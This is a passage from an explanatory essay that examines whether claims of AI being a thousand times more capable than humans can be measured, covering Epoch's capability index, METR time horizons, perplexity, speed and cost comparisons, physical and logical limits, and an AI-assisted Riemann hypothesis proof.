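- D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. When C equals D, the model should score 50%.
- α (alpha) is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as models get more capable.

Two benchmarks of equal difficulty can have very different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

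The index has risen quickly. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists GPT-6 Astra in first place at 166. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, so the frontier gained 24 points in about fifteen months. That is roughly 19 points a year, well above the 14 or so that Epoch estimated in September for the trend since late 2024.

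ECI scores can't show how many times more capable one model is than another. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so dividing the scores would make GPT-5 about 1.15 times as capable. Setting them at 30 and 50 would fit the data equally well and make it 1.67 times as capable. On an earlier version of the scale, GPT-5 originally scored 2.7. Epoch calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number".

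The formula does allow one kind of multiple, because each additional point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Fable 5.2 are 44 points apart. On ARC-AGI, the formula predicts a score of about 4% for the older model and 99.8% for the newer one, so the odds improve about ten thousandfold. On WeirdML, it predicts about 23% and 91%, so the odds improve only about 34 times. The multiple therefore depends on the benchmark, and is close to Son's ten thousand on ARC-AGI but about 300 times smaller on WeirdML.

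Even the claim that the points are equal steps rests on an assumption. The S-shaped curve in the formula is a convention, and a version with straight lines fits the data almost equally well. The Effective Altruism Forum essay compares this choice with the bell curve behind IQ scores. Epoch reports a margin of uncertainty around each score, which it revised in 2026 to make it better justified (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The margin accounts for noise in the scores but doesn't show whether going from 130 to 140 is as big an improvement as going from 160 to 170.

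Epoch calculates its index from the scores of AI models, so the index does not compare models with people. It can measure ability beyond the human range only while researchers can write problems that strong models sometimes get wrong and that someone can mark. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, so a system that answered every available question correctly would have no reliable place on the scale.

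A model's score also depends on which benchmarks Epoch counts. Astra scores 170 on mathematics alone and 164 on software engineering alone, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general score of 160. Because Epoch rescales each subject to the general index, the subject scores can't show whether models improve faster at mathematics than at programming.

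### Predicting the next word

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Measuring perplexity requires no human test-takers or questions.

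Perplexity can't fall below 1, where the model predicts every token with certainty, so a model that starts at 8 can improve at most eightfold, however capable it becomes. Real text is never fully predictable, so the actual limit is less than eightfold.

OpenAI's own graph also suggests that perplexity misses much of what people mean by intelligence. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, points out that the graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress between those models came from later training and from letting models reason before they answer. Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies, because each company splits text into tokens differently and trains on different data. Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity. Without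 such predictions, we can't tell from a 10% fall in a model's perplexity what new things it can do.

### Difficulty that doesn't depend on who takes the test

Epoch's difficulty scores depend on which models took the tests. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) instead proposes rating each question by what it demands of anyone who tries to answer it. Its 18 rubrics cover abilities such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding what other people think. *Scales++* (2025) builds on this method and uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate each question from 0 to 5 on each ability. A system then gets a profile, such as a high level for formal science and a lower one for social understanding, that predicts how it will do on questions it hasn't seen.

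The levels are "not specific to any population", so a question rated 4 stays a 4 whether a child, a professor or a computer attempts it. People and machines can therefore be placed on the same scales without assuming that their abilities correlate in the same way. But the scales are ordinal, so level 4 isn't necessarily twice as demanding as level 2.

The levels could express multiples if they were tied to how rare success is among people. Level 1 could be a task that one person in ten can do, level 2 one in a hundred, and so on. A thousandth as many people could do a task three levels higher. This resembles the IQ scale, but it would rate tasks, so anyone could look up how rare a system's best performance would be for a human.

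Like IQ, a rarity scale would run out. Its limit would be about level 9.9, where only one living person can do the task. A problem slightly too hard for the best living expert and one that no human could ever solve would both be above that level, and the scale could not distinguish them. Its top levels would be extrapolations, as the highest IQ scores are. The scale would be informative about systems within the human range, and could show that a system had exceeded that range, but not by how much.

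### Time horizons

METR measures tasks by the hours a skilled human needs to complete them. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it should succeed half the time. Time has a true zero, so this is a ratio scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates a model's horizon.

METR hires people with an average of about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. A task's length is the average time of their successful attempts. An AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate, which usually falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

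On this measure, GPT-4 managed tasks of about 3.5 minutes in 2023, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in the estimates that METR (2026) published in January. The May result of at least 16 hours was for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and METR warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable because the set of tasks was too easy. The set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or longer. METR had timed people on five of them, and the lengths of the rest were estimates.

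Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and the exponential trend continued. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) put the newest time horizon at about a working week for models such as GPT-6 Astra, and the doubling time at 3.6 months. He took both figures from The Information, so they are second-hand.

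### Ten more doublings

A thousandfold increase takes only about ten doublings, which would turn 16 hours into 16,384 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. At one doubling every four months, this would take 40 months. The date depends heavily on which period one extrapolates from.

| Doubling time | Basis | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's January 2026 estimate, models since 2024 | 2.4 years |
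| 3.6 months | Faisal's figure for the November 2026 update | 3 years |
| 4 months | Trend before the November update | 3.3 years |
| 131 days | METR's January 2026 estimate, models since 2023 | 3.6 years |
| 196 days | METR's January 2026 estimate, models since 2019 | 5.4 years |

If the trend holds, a model around 2030 will have a horizon a thousand times that of Mythos Preview. This compares two models, and doesn't mean the newer one would be a thousand times as capable as a person. The people METR timed don't have a horizon of 16 hours, or any fixed limit. Many people have finished projects that took them eight years. Fitting the same kind of curve to METR's testers gives them a horizon of about an hour and a half, according to the Effective Altruism Forum essay, but this is probably so short because hired testers have little reason to persist for days with a task that is going badly.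 By that standard, a model with a 40-hour horizon is already 27 times as capable as a skilled programmer, which hardly any programmer would accept.

The scale measures tasks by the known or estimated time a skilled person needs to complete them. A model with an eight-year horizon could do what a competent person would do in eight years, perhaps much faster, but the scale can't describe a task that no person could do in any length of time. The Forum essay asks how long an average physicist in 1915 would have taken to discover general relativity. For most physicists, the answer would have to be infinite or close to it.

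Doing many short tasks doesn't count as doing a long one. METR says that solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could split the work. Its long tasks are more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. The time horizon is therefore a better measure of sustained work than a count of finished tasks.

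The time a task takes also rises very steeply with its difficulty. A schoolchild who hasn't learned the multiplication tables may take a hundred times as long over a sum as an adult, and the adult would need weeks with a textbook to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics finishes in an hour. Few people would say that the student is hundreds of times better at mathematics than the adult. According to the essay, a model's horizon doubles with each rise of about six percentage points in the share of METR's tasks it completes. Ten doublings then add about 60 points, so the same improvement might appear as a fourfold rise in the share of tasks completed, from 20% to 80%, or as a thousandfold rise in the horizon.

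Taking the hours literally also leads to odd conclusions about AI progress. On METR's corrected figures, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress from the first computer to Opus 4.5. That fits poorly with how people who used both models would describe them, though someone could accept it, since an exponential process does add more in its latest doubling than in all the earlier ones together.

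### From test tasks to work

METR's tasks require no knowledge of a particular company, and a program can usually grade the results. METR notes that professionals who know a project would finish equivalent work faster than its testers. Its own engineers were about ten times faster on tasks that came from maintaining METR's code. A job that counts as 16 hours on the chart might take someone who knows the project an hour or two.

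OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of its researchers' tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and on 35% of tasks of four to eight hours. The 50% horizon in that work is therefore somewhere near two hours, while METR's newest figure is about a week. Success also varied a lot with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for running models.

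Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates how long a task agents can complete with 80% reliability. The result was about nine minutes for Google's internal tasks and 16 for OpenAI's, while estimates based on METR's chart were 41 and 33 times longer. Naam wanted to show that forecasts of imminent superintelligence rely on the wrong graph. His OpenAI figure involves some guesswork, but he adjusted it upwards to allow for vague or impossible requests, which weakens his case. OpenAI's success rates rose substantially between March and October, but a thousandfold rise in test hours may correspond to a much smaller rise in hours of actual work.

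The gap is probably widest on tasks that can't be checked automatically. In METR's November update, models did worse at work that calls for judgement than at coding. The models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers found useful, and were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. These tasks have no agreed length in hours, so the chart can't show how far behind the models are.

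### Speed and price

Speed is the easiest thing to express as a multiple of human performance. People speak English at about 150 words a minute and read silently at about 240. A model that produces 100 tokens a second, an ordinary speed for a commercial service, writes about 4,500 words a minute, which is 30 times as fast as people speak and 19 times as fast as they read. To write a thousand times faster than a person talks, a model would need to produce about 3,300 tokens a second. Only specialised chips running smaller models have come near that speed.

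Models read text much faster than they write it. A person needs a little over five hours to read a 75,000-word novel. A model that processes it in ten seconds is almost 1,900 times faster, so "a thousand times" is already true of reading speed. That doesn't make the model a thousand times better at reading, because the comparison leaves out how well each understood the book.

The speed advantage is far smaller than 1,900-fold when measured on finished work. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go, while a person would revise it repeatedly.

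Speed is a poor measure of ability, because a model can give better answers when it takes more time. A company can halve the waiting time by using more hardware without making the model smarter, and a model that must answer at once can't use its full ability. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra without letting it write out its reasoning, and put its 50% horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the tasks differ from METR's and Astra got nearly all of them right. Still, a companion that has to reply at the pace of spoken conversation is closer to a half-hour horizon than to one of a working week.

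Price is also a ratio scale. If a model costs $25 per million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a freelance writer who charges ten cents a word would charge $75,000 for the same amount, 3,000 times as much. The model's price advantage is much smaller on difficult work, because agents reason at length and try many approaches. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of agents in October came to $2,400 a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users used $23,000 or more a day. That provides a lot of help, but at more than a thousandth of the cost of a person.

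### Claims that these measures can support

The table shows what a factor of a thousand would amount to on each scale, and what it would compare.

| Measure | What a thousandfold difference means | What it can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Chess rating | 1,000 points scored for each of the opponent's | Two players at chess |
| Epoch index | Nothing for the points; on one benchmark, odds of success 1,000 times better | AI models on that benchmark |
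| Perplexity | Impossible, because the floor is 1 | Models that predict the same text |
| Rarity among people | A thousandth as many people succeed | Tasks, up to the limit of what one living person can do |
| Time horizon | Tasks that take a skilled person 1,000 times as long | Models, mainly on software work that a program can mark |
| Speed | The same output in a thousandth of the time | A model and a person doing the same job |
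| Price | The same output for a thousandth of the money | A model and a person doing the same job |

Only speed and price can meaningfully be compared as multiples between an AI and a person across many kinds of work, and only if the results are equally good. To support Wang's thousandfold claim, a scale would have to cover every field, include people and have a true zero, and none of these measurements does all three.

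Surveys can measure how much AI help is worth to people without defining intelligence. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of the people on their team. Taken literally, six researchers with agents are worth about as much as ten without, so the agents multiply a researcher's output by roughly 1.7. The respondents were enthusiasts at one company answering about one kind of work, and a good answer to a hard research question may be worth far more than the hours it saves. Still, these people use some of the strongest models every day for demanding work, and their median answer implies that agents less than double their output.

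## How much room there is above the best human performance

Better models might raise the gain in output that OpenAI's researchers reported. But extra intelligence may not improve much of a researcher's job, such as waiting for an experiment to finish. People can already do some tasks perfectly, leaving no room for improvement. Any careful child, for example, can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly. Nobody knows of a ceiling in mathematics, and in November 2026 an AI model helped find a proof that had eluded everyone since 1859.

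### Whether the world or the mind is the limit

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that a person's abilities depend on their body, upbringing, tools and the accumulated work of other people as well as their brain. He imagined a child of great potential born ten thousand years ago, who would have learned one language with a few thousand words, never learned to read, and had little chance to use that potential. By the same argument, a brilliant machine would depend on its surroundings, which would offer only so many problems it had the means to solve.

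Chollet also thought that extra intelligence stops bringing more success at a point well within the human range. Someone with an IQ of 130 is far more likely to succeed than someone with an IQ of 70, but he saw no sign that people with an IQ of 170 are more successful than those with 130. Richard Feynman, who won a Nobel Prize in physics, reportedly scored 126, as have many little-known scientists.

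The evidence goes against this second claim. Since the 1970s, American psychologists have followed a group of children who scored in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning at about age 13. As adults, those in the top quarter of that 1% have earned more doctorates and patents than those in the bottom quarter, even though the whole group was above the level where Chollet expected the benefits to end. The gap was far less than a thousandfold. But everyone in the study had a brain of the same basic design, so we can't learn much from the results about a mind built differently.

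His point about surroundings is stronger, but it applies only partly to AI systems. A model starts out with most of what people have written down, which the child born ten thousand years ago did not have. It may still lack instruments, laboratories and permission to use them, which limits what it can achieve at any given moment. A capable system could raise that limit by designing better instruments, as people have done.

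In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, for reasons similar to those that delayed the use of electric motors. Factory owners took about forty years to get much out of the motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. As Genewein and colleagues summarise this view, the effects of AI would be profound but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones. Someone could accept this and still believe that AI will be vastly more intelligent than people, since a society may be slow to make use of a very capable machine.

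Narayanan and Kapoor also think that few real tasks are limited by human ability as much as chess is. In many tasks, they argue, the outcome depends so much on chance that trained people already do nearly as well as possible, and what remains is "irreducible error". They made the testable prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams with simple software. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

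Human performance is a poor guide to where the limit lies. In 2018, Google researchers reported that they had trained a neural network on photographs of the back of the eye. Given one photograph of a man's eye and one of a woman's, the network could tell which was which about 97 times in 100. Eye doctors hadn't known that the difference was visible, so their guesses would have greatly understated how much could be learned from the photographs.

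Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that even an extremely intelligent system couldn't find the best action in an open-ended situation. Real decisions depend on many factors that affect one another, so the number of possible outcomes multiplies. Just 300 yes-or-no choices produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. No physical computer could examine them all, and Heylighen concludes that nobody can write down a complete measure of which outcomes are best.

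This rules out a perfect decision-maker, but it doesn't set a limit near the human level. People handle the same explosion of possibilities with experience and rules of thumb, and a machine might have better ones. Heylighen concedes that programs may eventually make better decisions than people, as long as nobody tries to write the values into them explicitly.

A related argument is that reliable data are scarce, and that thinking harder about the same observations soon stops producing anything new. Kelly's remark about the particle collider was one example. String theory is another, since physicists have worked on it for more than fifty years without an experiment that could test whether it describes the world.

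Some cases support the other side. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. Astronomers refined the measurement over the following decades, but nobody had the idea needed to explain it properly until Einstein developed general relativity in 1915. The two sides disagree mainly about how many cases like Mercury's remain, and nobody can count them in advance.

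### Limits that apply to any mind

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts groups of AI systems. They also list limits that apply to any mind, but admit that the list rarely settles whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible. Some of these limits are much closer than others to what people can already do.

Today's computers are very far from the limits that physics sets on computing. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. If each calculation erases a hundred bits, it needs at least 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, with its cooling and networking, uses about 8 × 10⁻¹³ joules per calculation, nearly three million times as much. The speed of light is a closer limit. A signal takes at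 least 85 milliseconds to travel through 17,000 kilometres of optical fibre, roughly the distance from London to Sydney, so a mind spread over both cities couldn't react as a whole faster than that. But a mind wouldn't need to be spread so widely to exceed a brain's computing power, because one building can hold far more than that.

The time experiments take is a much nearer limit. In January 2020, Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes Covid-19, and the American company Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later. Testing and production took eleven months, and the US regulator authorised the vaccine in December, so a designer a thousand times faster would have saved only about two days.

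The same arithmetic applies to any project that mixes thinking with waiting. If waiting takes up 20% of a project, a mind that thinks infinitely fast would finish in a fifth of the time. A thousandfold speedup is possible only if waiting takes less than 0.1% of the original time.

A more intelligent designer could also choose better experiments, which may matter more than speed. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. A designer who always picked a drug that worked would get ten times as many successes from the same trials. This would transform medicine, but the gain is still a hundred times smaller than Wang's factor. Computer simulations could replace some trials and increase the gain, but Genewein and colleagues point out that nobody can yet simulate living things, economies or the weather precisely enough to do without studying the real systems.

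Imperfect observation can also limit performance to near the human level. In 2020, the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported a contest in which 160 teams tried to predict how children and their families would be faring when the children were 15. The teams had thousands of facts about each of some 4,000 families, collected from the child's birth to age nine. The best entries explained about a fifth of the variation in school grades and about a twentieth of the variation in outcomes such as eviction. They did little better than a simple formula that used four facts.

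The teams used very different methods and made similar predictions, which suggests that the survey lacked the information needed to do better and that more intelligence wouldn't have helped. But an AI that followed someone through the day, as Zuckerberg's glasses would, could learn many things that no survey asks about. That would raise the limit on prediction, though nobody knows how far.

In a chaotic system, small errors grow until the prediction is useless. The French astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated that an error in the Earth's position grows tenfold every ten million years, so an error of 15 metres today becomes 150 metres in ten million years and 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, in a hundred million. Measuring the position a thousand times more accurately would extend a hundred-million-year forecast by only thirty million years, so human astronomers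 are already close to the limit of how far ahead the planets' positions can be predicted.

Computational complexity concerns problems that need impractical amounts of calculation. A salesman who must visit 20 cities can choose among about 6 × 10¹⁶ round trips, and the number grows very quickly as cities are added. Finding the shortest trip can be extremely hard, but good ones are easy to find. People who sketch a route by eye through a few dozen cities usually come within about 10% of the shortest, so a machine could usually save them no more than about a tenth of the distance. Genewein and colleagues point out more generally that approximate solutions often do far better than the theoretical worst case.

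For other problems, an almost correct answer is useless. A 128-bit encryption key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a data centre that could test 10²¹ a second would need some ten billion years to try them all. Only a flaw in the cipher would help, and an intelligent machine might find one. Researchers believe that many problems have no such shortcut, but they haven't proved it, so it is uncertain where this limit lies. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have recently produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size.

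Logic limits a superintelligence as much as it limits people. In 1940 Kurt Gödel showed that the usual axioms of mathematics, if consistent, can't disprove the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets. In 1963 Paul Cohen showed that they can't prove it either, so even a superintelligence couldn't settle it without new axioms. Until recently, as far as anyone knew, the Riemann hypothesis might also have been true but unprovable from the usual axioms.

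### Mathematics

If AI can go far beyond people anywhere, it should happen early in mathematics, where checking a result takes no experiment.

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's test of math problems whose answers a computer can check. Its hardest part, Tier 4, has research-level problems that can take a specialist weeks. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of 43 problems (97.6%), and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported these figures in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected many errors in the meantime and the set had shrunk from 50 problems to 43.

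The rise, taken at face value, multiplies the odds of success about 800 times, but Epoch's specialists wrote the problems and already knew the answers. A perfect score can show that one system matches a whole group of specialists, each in their own field, which no individual could do, but the system would have to solve a problem nobody had solved to show that it goes beyond what people have achieved.

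The Riemann hypothesis was such a problem. The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are spread out, and Riemann conjectured that all its zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the hypothesis the "most classical and compelling" of the seven problems for which the institute offers $1 million each. According to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, some forecasters had expected it to remain unsolved until 2035. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had suggested in October that people and AI together might prove it by 2050.

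On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. He did not publish an ordinary written proof. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted about 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the code.

The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its library of established mathematics, Mathlib, certified that the code proves the real hypothesis and that the proof is valid. Their joint statement, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), is endorsed by the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the language, and by the Mathlib Initiative.

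Dozens of people compiled the code and got identical results. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end is exactly the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted. Several programs, written in different languages, checked the logic, and two of those programs have been mathematically proven unable to accept a false proof. Having one computer check another's work isn't circular here, because the two work differently. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean's checker applies fixed rules of logic and, unlike a language model, does no statistical guessing.

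So the proof already had strong support when Wang wrote his post on 22 November. Maier notes that a few slow checks were still running that morning, and that none had rejected the proof. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge's code also proves a generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, but not for all L-functions.

#### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

Alpöge chose the approach, starting from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who had proved a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov used polynomials whose zeros repeat many times, which have no obvious equivalent for ordinary whole numbers. The new proof replaces them with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts. Accounts differ on where the chain came from. Maier writes that Alpöge's note credits the idea to Claude. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann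 Hypothesis* credits the chain to Alpöge and its length to Claude, and International Business Times UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) also attributes the length to Claude.

"Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," Alpöge wrote, as Mint quotes him, and he said that he hadn't mastered large parts of the mathematics. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought Alpöge had been central in telling Claude which ideas to explore. In a news report reposted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Strogatz compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". The proof is evidence about an expert working with an AI, and doesn't show what Claude would have done without him.

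#### A proof nobody fully understands

James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medal winner, said that no human, including Alpöge, yet fully understands the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). At first the proof seemed too long for anyone to understand, and several newspapers repeated Alpöge's statement that the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. He later said the page count had been a joke and apologised, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

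The code was enormous, but much of it was unnecessary. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. At ten seconds a line, a full-time reader would need more than 23 years to read the original and about five weeks to read the shortest version, though reading a line of Lean is not the same as understanding it. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who checked the short version, has also written a 15-step explanation of the main argument, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. There are also longer accounts of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, but AI did much of the writing and no independent mathematician has fully reviewed them.

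If mathematicians do come to understand the proof, AI's advantage will have been in finding it. Most students are in a similar position with Newton's results, which they can learn but could not have discovered.

The Clay institute hasn't awarded its prize for the Riemann hypothesis. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute hadn't decided. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reported on 6 December that the institute doesn't think a computer check alone meets the rules, which also require that mathematicians understand the proof and that it gain broad acceptance. Some reports have confused the prize with the problem. For example, TRT Haber's *Clay Matematik Enstitüsü, 167 yıllık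 matematik probleminin yapay zekayla çözüldüğü iddiasını araştırıyor* still wrongly describes the hypothesis as unproved, when only the prize and the explanation remain open.

Another attempt, made without AI, complicates the comparison with people. Also on 20 November, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete proof that takes a different route, after almost 12 years of work. Brian Conrad of Stanford University, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, called it credible and without major gaps, according to the report on Off the Kuff. Masullo said it wasn't yet fit to submit.

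If Masullo's proof holds, one determined person could solve the problem, and AI's measurable advantage was speed. Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, about six weeks, so he and Claude were roughly a hundred times faster than Masullo. That figure overstates AI's advantage because it leaves out the years Alpöge had spent learning the subject.

Logic gives a reason to expect more room than this. Turing's theorem implies that no computer can decide, for every statement, whether it has a proof. If a formula gave a maximum length for the shortest proof of each provable statement, a computer could decide this by trying every candidate up to that length, so no such formula exists. Even the shortest proofs of some short statements must therefore be too long for anyone to read in a lifetime, though a machine could still find and check a few of them. Nobody knows whether any statements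 that mathematicians care about need proofs this long. The rapid shrinking of the Riemann proof suggests that even some very famous ones do not.

### Forecasting world events

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't get far ahead of people at forecasting, because chance limits how accurate any forecast can be. Forecasters usually measure their accuracy with the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the result. If someone gives an event a 70% chance and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09. If it doesn't happen, the score is 0.7², or 0.49. Zero is perfect, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25.

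Suppose the true chance of an event is *p* and the forecaster says *q*. Over many such events the average score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first part comes from chance, so no forecaster can remove it. The second part is the forecaster's own error, which a better forecaster can reduce to zero.

| True chance of the event | Best possible average score | Average score of a forecast ten points too high |
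|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 |

A forecaster whose probabilities are always off by ten percentage points still scores close to the best possible, except on very unlikely events, so no system can have a thousandth of that forecaster's prediction error.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a continuing test, ForecastBench, that compares AI models with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests. In October 2025 the superforecasters scored 0.081, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 (lower is better). The institute extended the trend and expected models to draw level around November 2026, with a plausible range from the end of 2025 to early 2028. GPT-4.5 dates from February 2025 and is now far from the strongest model, so the gap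 has probably narrowed. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted only that AI wouldn't pull meaningfully ahead, so a tie would be consistent with their prediction.

It is hard to tell how far below 0.081 the best possible score is. A perfect forecaster would score 0.081 on a set of questions that each had a true chance of about 9%. The superforecasters may have been nearly perfect on questions like those, or well short of perfect on questions that were more predictable than they realised.

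Chance also depends on what the forecaster knows. The statistician Persi Diaconis and his colleagues had a machine built that makes a tossed coin land the same way every time, though people treat coin tosses as random. An election that looks like a 60–40 contest to a newspaper reader might look like 80–20 to someone who had read every local report in every district. A model can read all of those reports, so its lowest possible error may be lower than a person's. But some events depend on a decision that somebody hasn't made yet, which no amount of reading would reveal.

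A small edge in accuracy can be worth a lot. If someone knows that a coin comes up heads 51% of the time, their Brier score is 0.2499, only slightly better than the 0.25 of someone who thinks the coin is fair. Yet if they place 10,000 even-money bets of £1 on heads, they can expect to win about £200, and they have a 98% chance of finishing ahead. A system that barely beats people on the Brier score could grow rich if it could place enough bets, even though it would be only slightly better at forecasting.

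### The weather

Weather forecasters have better data than political forecasters, and their models rest on well-understood physics. Their forecasts have improved by about a day per decade, so a five-day forecast is now roughly as good as a four-day one was ten years ago. Forecasts of day-to-day weather in temperate regions are useful up to about ten days ahead.

In 2019 the meteorologist Fuqing Zhang and colleagues tested how much further ahead forecasters could predict the weather. They ran two leading weather models from nearly identical starting conditions and watched the forecasts diverge. Reducing the errors in today's starting measurements tenfold would extend forecasts by up to five days. Even with better measurements, they found a limit of about two weeks, which seemed to come from the atmosphere itself.

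Edward Lorenz, a pioneer of chaos theory, explained in 1969 why better measurement can extend weather forecasts only so far. Errors in small features, such as a gust of wind, spread to larger ones, and small features change faster than large ones. In ordinary turbulence, each time forecasters halve the size of the smallest feature they can measure, they gain only about 63% as much forecast time as the previous halving added. If the first halving adds one hour, the total gain after many halvings is 1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + ... hours, which never exceeds about 2.7 hours.

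AI has changed weather forecasting mostly by making it faster. GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model described in 2023, produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one machine, while the leading European system needed about an hour on a supercomputer. GraphCast was also more accurate on about 90% of the measures its developers tested, though by modest margins.

Some recent work suggests that the two-week limit may be too strict. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim used records of past weather to find the starting conditions that would have given GraphCast its best forecasts. From those conditions, its forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days. But finding them required knowing the later weather, which forecasters don't know. Tobias Selz and George Craig had also found that very small errors grew much too slowly in a similar AI model, so such models may make the atmosphere look more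 predictable than it is. Even if 30-day forecasts proved possible, that would be only three times the present range.

### Where a thousandfold lead is possible

An AI could far outperform people on problems with an immense number of possible solutions, if people can try only a few of them and good solutions can be recognized quickly. Proofs and much computer programming fit this description, and the design of chips and molecules may too, to the extent that simulations are reliable. Even in these fields, "a hundred times better" would refer to speed or the number of problems solved. If a system proved a hundred theorems in the time a leading mathematician needed for one, people could agree that it was far ahead without defining intelligence.

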